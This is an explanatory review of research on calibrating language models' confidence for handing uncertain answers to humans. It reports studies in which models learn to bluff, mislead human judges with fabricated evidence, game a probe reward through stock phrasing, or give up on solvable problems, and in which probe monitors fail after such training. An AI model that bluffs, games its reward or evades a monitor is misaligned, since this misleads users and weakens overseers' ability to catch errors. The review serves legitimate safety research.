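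Within these rules, a developer can choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. This suits a handover trigger if missed handovers do more harm than false alarms. One example is f = c for right answers and g = c + ln(1 − c) for wrong ones, where c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. The Brier score would penalise both errors equally. In most tests, rewards of this type reduced overconfidence, but sometimes accuracy suffered. With the example above, accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics collection was 33%, compared with 53% when training rewarded only right answers.

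A model that gives up harms a handover system differently from one trained on agreement. An answer of "Unknown" at 0% confidence goes to the human, so it isn't a missed handover, but it creates extra work when the model could have got the question right. Standard calibration measures don't show this extra work, because they count each "Unknown" as a wrong answer with exactly the right confidence.

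### Keeping the two rewards apart

Even a model that already answers well can learn to give up. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model first for accuracy and then for confidence alone. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked for the value of x that makes two vectors parallel, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

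This happened even though their reward gives the model less incentive to fail than the ordinary Brier score does. The reward compares the stated confidence, c, with the share of right answers in a group of n responses to the same question. If each response has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p)/n. The model can remove the second term by always failing. With n = 16 and p = 0.3, that term is only 0.013, compared with 0.21 under the ordinary Brier score. Even this small incentive may be enough when nothing in the reward favours right answers.

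Li and colleagues' solution is to train for accuracy and confidence together but apply each reward to different tokens. The model states its confidence before it answers. The confidence reward changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens, and the accuracy reward only those of the answer tokens. The confidence reward therefore doesn't directly train the model to give worse answers.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with either separate rewards or a single combined reward. On mathematics and factual questions, the two methods were about equally good at ranking correct answers above errors. On programming, which this training did not include, the AUROC was 0.74 with separate rewards and 0.52 with the combined reward. Accuracy was similar except on mathematics, where it was about 50% with separate rewards and about 53% with the combined reward.

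Stating confidence first also allows an early handover. The score appears after about ten tokens, compared with about 840 when a model answers mathematics problems first. The early score can reflect only how hard the question looks, because the model has not yet worked out an answer.

### When confidence stays on a few values

A model can also fail to benefit from a well-designed reward because it rarely states low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and even its wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

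Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. Wang and colleagues show that, for one answer, the average push towards stating a particular confidence value is

probability of stating it × (its average reward − the average reward over all values)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence 99 times in 100 and 30% the other time. Under the Brier reward, the honest value of 30% averages −0.21, compared with −0.566 across all responses. The push towards 30% is the probability of stating it multiplied by its advantage over the overall average, which gives 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about 25 times as strong. There is also a 92% chance that no response in a group of eight states 30%, in which case the group provides no direct evidence of how that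 value scores.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that combines a reward for right answers with the Brier score at weight 1. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The model's confidence mostly shifted between a few high values, which can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy without improving that separation. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

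Although AUROC was flat in the earlier result, it averaged 0.824 for the trained model across eight mathematics tests, compared with 0.719 for the original. The reward therefore improved ranking, at least on subjects close to the training data.

Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, to expose the model to a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, right answers get 65% and wrong ones 15%. The training set contains an equal number of responses at each confidence value. The model learns confidence from all of them but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

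The table shows this method with RLCR, alongside training without it. Each figure averages eight test sets:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE: mathematics / other subjects | AUROC: mathematics / other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.719 / 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 / 0.515 | 0.732 / 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.824 / 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning on varied confidence, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.182 | 0.863 / 0.713 |

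The extra stage improved the results in both columns. It also reduced calibration error and improved ranking when used with four other confidence rewards. But all the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, and ranking improved much less on other subjects, where RLCR with the extra stage raised AUROC by only 0.056 over the released model.

### How far CALIBER's gains carry over

*CALIBER* gives more detailed results on new subjects. Its models state their confidence before and after reasoning. The training scores the first statement against the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second against whether the particular answer was right. It also rewards right answers.

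At first, training narrowed the confidence stated before reasoning to a handful of values. The success rate is the same for every attempt at a question, so if the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the rewards hardly differ and it learns little from them. A warm-up stage that trained only this early confidence solved the problem. The warm-up took 400 of the 500 training steps on a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 on one with 30 billion.

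These results are for the larger model. Where a method produces two confidence statements, they use the one given after the answer. All the methods trained on mathematics. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions.

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | Right answers only: ECE / AUROC | RLCR: ECE / AUROC | CALIBER: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
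| Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

The larger model's gains carried over well to science and trivia. Its calibration error on GPQA was almost as low as on mathematics, although GPQA has only 198 questions. On TriviaQA, its calibration got worse, but its ranking was better than on mathematics. The smaller model did worse on science, with a calibration error of 0.093 and an AUROC of only 0.585.

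The larger model was still overconfident on SimpleQA. It got only about one answer in twenty right, but its calibration error of 0.399 means that its average confidence was probably close to 45%. That is far better than the roughly 99% produced by training on right answers alone. But a trigger that treated 45% as the true chance of being right would greatly underestimate the risk of error.

The gains seem to come partly from matching each statement of confidence to its own target. In a comparison run with the two targets swapped, the larger model's calibration error was 0.143 instead of 0.025 on GPQA, and 0.256 instead of 0.111 on TriviaQA.

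The confidence stated after reasoning also depends on whether the answer is right, but only slightly. On the three outside tests, the smaller model's stated confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points from before reasoning to after it when the answer was right, and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. The confidence stated before reasoning therefore accounted for most of the final confidence.

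A low calibration error can be misleading, as one of the competing methods shows. It is a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method that asks for confidence only before the answer and does not separate the rewards. On mathematics, the larger model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its calibration error was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. These figures and the model's accuracy are almost exactly what would result from stating about 80% confidence on every question, which happened to be close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics. On SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time, a trigger with a threshold below 80% would have released nearly every error.

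## When does training teach a model to bluff?

A model can learn to sound sure even when training does not reward confidence itself. This can happen if wrong claims are not penalized, or if the grader cannot tell that a claim is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where errors carry no penalty. It compares language models to students taking an exam where a blank scores no more than a wrong answer.

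### Tests that reward guessing

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with probability p of being right averages p by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

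The guesses begin in pre-training. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name predicts a birthday. For facts without a pattern, the researchers prove that a calibrated model's error rate after pre-training is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace these guesses with "I don't know", but a developer who compares versions of a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one that guesses.

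They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). A model therefore needs more than 50% confidence to gain from guessing when the penalty is 1, more than 75% when it is 3, and more than 90% when it is 9.

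The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The error rates below follow from the published scores:

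| Model | Right answers: without / with safeguard | Wrong answers: without / with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 28% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 44% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 47% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 30% / 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, even when the question did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering.

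The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but not that they caused the models to guess, because nobody trained a model under different scoring. Other explanations for hallucination include a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, answers that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Both can be right, because a model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood but also never gives the true answer.

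The other explanation is that training on human preferences can reward agreeable or confident answers, regardless of what the tests measure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines these explanations, arguing that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that tests and reward models add to it.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for errors, so a test that states one is less like real use. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers.

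A guess does little harm to a handover system if the uncertainty signal still reveals it. For example, a calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365. Even if it states one date without hedging, a trigger based on token probabilities would catch the guess. Training is more dangerous when it makes the model give an unsupported answer a probability close to 1.

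### Training on human approval

In an early experiment on this danger, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback or an imitation of it (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human judges had three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program.

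| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the model's accuracy. On the stories, the trained model made up more believable evidence. On the programs, its faulty code was harder to read and more often passed the tests the judges wrote.

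Later work weakened the result on stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) checked the original code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The answering model saw only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Neither kind of model could learn which answers were right, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

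When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. The original team told them it had deliberately left information out, because human judges often lack it too.

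The large effect of the full stories suggests that bluffing depends on how well the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The original experiment did not deliberately vary this.

### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) control exactly what the reward checks. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm the claim by running the program on that input. But no test can confirm the answer "correct", because a program that passes every test may still contain a bug.

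The model earns a reward of r when it calls a program "buggy" and the checker accepts its certificate, which here is an input that makes the program fail. It earns b for answering "correct", which is not checked. If the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Answering "buggy" and offering an input is an attempt, which earns r with probability p, the share of the model's certificates that the checker accepts.

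The training algorithm is GRPO without its usual division by the group's standard deviation. If k of n answers to a question are bluffs, the expected group average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the average payoff of each kind of answer gives

average advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

average advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

Whenever a group contains both attempts and bluffs, training favours attempts if pr is greater than b and bluffs if pr is smaller. The baseline prediction is therefore that the model stays honest when pr/b is above 1. This is Chow's rule, except that the certain payoff goes to a bluff instead of an abstention.

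If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.7, training favors attempts only when the reward r for a valid certificate is more than b ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times the reward b for a bluff. If b is 0.6, r must be more than 0.86. Suppose half the group bluffs. When r is 0.8, a valid certificate gets a third more reward than a bluff, but attempts average only 0.56. Each bluff then has an advantage of +0.02 and attempts average −0.02, so training still teaches the model to bluff. When r is 1.0, attempts average 0.70, and the advantages become −0.05 for bluffs and +0.05 for attempts.

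### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on three tasks. Most runs used logic puzzles, in which the model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A proof certifies "provable", and a list of everything that follows from the rules certifies "unprovable". A checker could verify both, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for "provable" without a valid proof, to imitate the unchecked answer "correct" in programming. Some models first went through "sharpening", extra training that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised p.

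On the puzzles, honesty is the share of unprovable puzzles that the model calls unprovable. On code, it is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, and on school mathematics, the share of problems that it answers instead of saying "I don't know". A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. The table gives the ratios pr/b on either side of the change, with p measured before the run:

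| Condition | p | Nearest ratio at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
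| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. But some of the intervals for the threshold are wide, and most of their endpoints are each based on a single run. For code, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

The mathematics runs are also relevant to the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer earned a reward of 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −L. Adding L to every reward leaves the comparisons within a group unchanged and gives b = L for "I don't know" and r = 1 + L for a right answer. The condition pr/b > 1 then becomes L < p/(1 − p), which is L < 2.34 for this model.

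With a penalty of about 9.4, the model in both runs ended up answering "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This penalty corresponds to a 90% confidence requirement, close to one that Kalai and colleagues suggest, and it taught the model to say it didn't know the answers to problems it could solve. At a penalty of 2.9, just beyond the predicted limit, the model still answered 94% of problems, because training had raised its accuracy above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile.

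These runs do not refute the case for penalties in tests. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty, but the prompt in these runs only asked the model to say "I don't know" if it was not sure. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters. The choice of training questions can also help. Song and colleagues (2025), whom Bottman and Oblomkov cite, restored refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by adding such problems to training and rewarding refusal only on those.

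### Why honesty can fall before it recovers

The baseline looks only at buggy programs. On correct programs, "correct" is the right answer, so training makes the model say it more often, and this habit spreads to the buggy ones. Honesty therefore rises from the start only if

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ is the pull from the correct programs. For code, κ = s × W(correct) ÷ W(buggy). To get W, Bottman and Oblomkov add up h(1 − h) over the programs in each class, where h is the probability that the model says "buggy". A program adds 0.25 if the model is evenly divided and nothing if it always gives the same verdict, because a group of identical verdicts gives training no contrast to learn from. The factor s measures how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs.

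For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so κ was 0.92. The p in this formula also gives more weight to programs on which the model is still undecided. After adjusting for that, honesty should rise from the start only if pr/b is above about 2.1. Below that, honesty should first fall, then recover as the model settles on the correct programs and κ shrinks.

Each pair of figures shows the share of buggy programs called buggy, then the share of correct programs called correct:

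| pr/b | Qwen coder | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the coder called none of the buggy programs buggy at step 30 and had recovered to only 39% by step 100. A coder trained without the correct programs called 92% of the buggy ones buggy by step 10, which supports the explanation. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

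The same spillover explains why rewarding the honest verdict too heavily does harm. The measured gradients predict that, above a ratio of about 2.2, the push towards "buggy" outweighs the opposing push from the correct programs themselves. At a ratio of 3, both models did call about half of the correct programs buggy. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, the coder's overall accuracy would be 73% before training, 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at 3. If every "buggy" verdict sent the program to a human, the highest ratio would miss the fewest bugs but raise by far the most false alarms.

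On the two-level puzzles, the early drop in honesty was smaller. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% at the first checks, then recovered to at least 94%. Over-rewarding had at most a small effect there, because a valid proof of a provable puzzle earned more reward than a bluff, which kept those verdicts stable.

### Improving before the attempts die out

Training can also restore honesty in a run that starts with pr/b just below 1. A checker rewards only valid certificates, so p rises as the model gets better at producing them. Honesty recovers if pr/b passes 1 while the model still makes some attempts, but if the attempts stop first, the model has none left to improve and p stops rising.

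To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the original p, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both give the same average reward at the start, but the lottery's does not increase as the model improves.

| Puzzles and starting pr/b | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
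|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs, 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Two-level proofs, 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four runs) | 0% to 1% (four runs) |
| Two-level proofs, 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Three-level proofs, 0.92 | 20% to 47% (three runs) | 0% to 0.2% (three runs) |

In the four checked runs at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before it recovered. Over the same period, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.07. Attempting only easy puzzles might have raised p, but that accounted for just 1 point of a 12-point improvement in the certificates the model produced during training.

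In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine checked runs, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. The lottery did no serious harm above the threshold, so random rewards alone do not cause the collapse.

The researchers also simulated this process and recorded a forecast for the three-level puzzles at 0.92 before those runs finished. The forecast was that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. No checked run survived and every lottery run collapsed, but honesty fell faster than forecast in the first 40 steps.

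### Paying generously first

Because p can rise and κ can fall during training, a lower reward may be enough later than at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting with a large reward for valid certificates. The developer can lower it once the trained model's own p makes pr/b greater than 1 at the lower reward.

On the two-level puzzles, one model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3. The reward was then cut to a level that would give the original model a ratio of 0.95. The trained model's p was 0.87, which made its ratio 1.06, and it stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps. When the lottery replaced the checker during the first 100 steps, p did not improve, and honesty dropped to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

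On the three-level puzzles, sharpening served as the generous phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs then continued at the lower reward, where honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. Models trained at that reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. The comparison somewhat favours the schedule because sharpening added 200 steps of training.

The researchers did not try the schedule on code. The range of usable ratios would be smaller there, because a generous phase with a ratio much above 2 teaches the model to call correct programs buggy.

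It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial training. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and each code result comes from one run. The researchers calculate that standard GRPO would move the threshold on the two-level puzzles to a ratio of about 0.77, but they did not train a model with it.

The researchers also designed the rewards to allow bluffing. On the puzzles, a reward given only for valid certificates kept honesty at 90% or more throughout. On code, they chose not to run tests that would have exposed every buggy program, so that these programs could stand in for ones with bugs that real tests miss. The experiments therefore show what happens when a reward has such a gap, but provide little evidence about how often real rewards have one.

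### A fixed probe after the collapse

A collapsed model labels almost every unprovable puzzle "provable". Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe to test whether its activations still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. They trained the probe before the reinforcement learning, on activations at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts before the model answers. A positive score means "provable". The probe was 99% accurate on puzzles held out from its training.

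They then applied the same probe, with the same weights and the same cutoff at zero, to the models after reinforcement learning. These are some of the results for two-level puzzles:

| Reward and starting pr/b | Model's honesty | Accuracy of the old probe at its old cutoff | AUROC of the old probe | Accuracy of a newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, 0.40 | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
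| Checker, 0.80 | 0% | 64.2% | 0.976 | 97.5% |
| Lottery, 0.95 | 1% | 72.5% | 0.987 | 97.9% |
| Checker, 0.93 | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| Checker, 0.95 | 85% | 95.0% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| Checker, 3.00 | 100% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.6% |

In the ten collapsed models, the old probe still separated the two classes well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its old cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the unprovable puzzles as provable.

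Unprovable puzzles had average scores between −9 and −18 in models that stayed honest, but between +2 and +13 in collapsed models. Provable puzzles in the collapsed models averaged between +22 and +27. A cutoff between the two groups would still have separated them, but most unprovable puzzles now scored above zero instead of below it.

Suppose a monitor sends a puzzle to a human when the model says "provable" but the probe's score is below zero. Before the reinforcement learning, the monitor would catch nearly every false "provable". After a collapse, the model calls nearly all of 1,000 unprovable puzzles "provable", and the monitor fails to send about 550 to 980 of them to the human. In those cases, the human would see no disagreement between the model and the monitor. This can happen even when the probe's AUROC is above 0.9.

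Resetting the cutoff with newly labelled puzzles would recover much of the loss. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff with a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 75% of the false verdicts in the worst of the ten models and 97% in the best.

The old probe would still be more useful than agreement across samples. In most of the lottery runs below the threshold, the model eventually gave the honest verdict on only about 1% of its attempts at unprovable puzzles. At that rate, repeated samples would usually all give the same bluff, and token probabilities wouldn't reveal it either.

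A probe will not always keep its ranking. Wen and colleagues tried one on their trained programming model, and it detected faulty programs little better than chance. That probe was trained on a pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", whereas the puzzle probe was trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the task itself. On the three-level puzzles, where the original puzzle probe was only 90% accurate, its AUROC in collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Nabi (2026) in which GRPO rotated the direction that a probe relies on. Such a rotation could damage the ranking as well as the cutoff. Bottman and Oblomkov's own probe result covers only the puzzles and one token position.

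A routine check of the monitor could easily miss the shifted cutoff. The old probe still classified almost every provable puzzle correctly, so if only 5% of an operator's test cases were unprovable, its accuracy would be at least 95% even in the worst collapsed model. The operator would see the fault only by measuring accuracy on the unprovable cases separately.

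## Does a detector stay accurate once a model has been trained against it?

Running a probe costs far less than checking a model's claims on the web or asking an expert, so developers have a reason to use the probe's score as a training reward. But training can then improve the score without improving the answers. Rewards for stated confidence limit this risk when they are based on an answer key, but when the probe supplies the reward, there is no separate check on whether its score is right.

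### Three ways to get a better score

Suppose a probe gives wrong answers an error score of 0.8 and right answers 0.1. If 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, the average score is 0.24. Training that rewards a lower average can lower the score in three ways. The model can make fewer errors. It can make the same errors but word them in a way that the probe associates with right answers. Or its internal states can change so that the same wrong answers, in the same words, get lower scores.

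The average score can be the same in both outcomes. It falls to 0.135 if the number of errors drops from 200 to 50, but also if all 200 errors remain and now score 0.275 each. A handover trigger with a threshold of 0.5 would catch all 50 errors in the first case and miss all 200 in the second.

The outcome depends partly on how the developer connects the probe to training. In some set-ups, gradients pass through the probe. A gradient measures how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the probe's score. A linear probe computes this score as σ(w · h + b) from the activations h, so training can use the gradient to move h against the weights w. If w · h + b falls from 2 to −1, the probe's estimated probability of error falls from 88% to 27%, even if the answer stays the same.

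In other set-ups, the probe supplies only a number. The model writes a response, the probe scores it, and reinforcement learning changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of ln p(response)

Here p(response) is the probability that the model gives to its response. The probe's weights do not appear in the gradient, so training makes well-scored responses more probable without directly optimizing the activations to improve the score. The activations still change as a side effect, which can alter the score if the probe reads them from the model being trained. A developer can prevent this by running each response through a fixed copy of the original model and applying the probe to that copy's activations, so that the score depends only on the text.

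| How training uses the probe | Direct push on the activations? | Can changed activations affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients pass through a probe on the trained model | Yes | Yes |
| Reward from a probe on the trained model | No | Yes, as a side effect |
| Reward from a probe on a fixed copy | No | No |

Even with a fixed copy, a model can still earn reward through its wording. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that, in some experiments, models trained directly against an internal monitor have learned to evade it.

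### Goodfire's experiment with hallucinations

The most favourable result comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims, using a fixed copy of the model for scoring. The evidence is Goodfire's own account, in the paper and a web article of the same title.

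The system uses a chain of four probes. As the model writes a long factual answer, a localisation probe finds each checkable claim, and a classification probe estimates whether the claim is false. If the estimate is high enough, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim. A retraction probe or a correction probe then scores the response. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fact-checked claims using web search.

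The reward multiplies the score from the retraction or correction probe by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. A response that scores well on the probe but reads badly therefore gets a low reward. Training lasted 360 steps. For the first 300, the probe-based rewards cost about $3,800 to compute, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

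On held-out questions, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For every 100 hallucinations in the original answers, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer of them | 10 |
| Corrections already in the text influence what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims (net) | 13 |
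| Total | 58 |

Only the first row shows a change in the model that persists without the monitor. That change was a by-product, because the reward scored the model's corrections and not its original answers. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors simply by making fewer claims.

The other 48 depend on running the probes while the model writes, and part of that benefit needs no reinforcement learning. The original model achieved a total reduction of about 31% when it used the same monitor and inserted its own corrections into the text. The trained system achieved the same reduction when its corrections were left out of the text. Inserting corrections also lowered the number of claims to 59.1 per answer, which may explain a small part of the result in the second row.

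At the end, the system sampled 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. To test whether the reward probes still worked after training, Prasad and colleagues ran them on activations from the trained model instead of the fixed copy. The selected responses fixed or retracted false claims at essentially the same rates with either. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations".

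The experiment did not really test that comparison. The rewards came from a copy that never changed, so changing the trained model's representations could not have earned any reward. The result does show that 360 steps of this training left those representations readable. The experiment also tests only ranking, because the system just has to pick the best of several responses. A handover threshold could still fail, as one did when Bottman and Oblomkov applied a fixed probe to models that had learned to bluff.

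The classification probe is the one most like an uncertainty signal, and it was never used as a reward. Its AUROC was 0.94 in validation on the original model. On the trained model's answers with inserted corrections, it caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues do not report these two rates for the original model, so the effect of training on this probe is unclear.

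Gemini graded the final answers with much the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If the grading repeated mistakes in the labels, the results could look better than they are, although Goodfire also checked samples by hand. Prasad and colleagues say that further training might still teach the model to evade the probes, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

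### A near-perfect probe that ruined performance

In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had a more accurate probe but a much worse outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model receives three or four numbers and a target and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals the target. A program can check every answer exactly.

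They first trained the model for 100 steps with rewards from this program, which raised accuracy from 29% to 55%. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right. A probe trained before the reinforcement learning still reached 0.95 on the new model, so training for right answers had done little damage to the detector.

The probe was also useful when it was used only to select answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the system released only the highest-scoring half of the answers, 98% were right.

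Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the program's reward with the probe's estimate that the answer would be right. They made two runs, one from the model that had already trained on Countdown with exact rewards and one from the earlier version. The program kept scoring the answers, but its scores no longer affected training:

| Training step | Already trained with exact rewards: probe / program | Earlier version: probe / program |
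|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.86 / 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 / 0.39 | 0.99 / 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.17 |

The program gives a readable wrong answer a score of 0.1, so the average score overstates accuracy. In a separate test that counted the model's first answer, accuracy fell from 55% to 24% in one run and from 29% to 7% in the other.

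A handover trigger based on this probe, with a threshold of 0.5, would have released nearly every answer, although about three-quarters of the answers were wrong even in the better of the two runs. The average score was 0.99, so fewer than 2% of answers can have scored below 0.5. In the better run, both scores rose slightly over the first 20 steps, so an early check would have found nothing wrong.

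The cause was mainly wording. Correct solutions in the probe's training data often contained phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", so the probe had learned to associate that style with success. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such features. In the run from the earlier version, every response came to contain at least three of them, compared with 15% of responses from the model trained with exact rewards. The features' correlation with correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. One response with a target of 25 reasoned in this style and then answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

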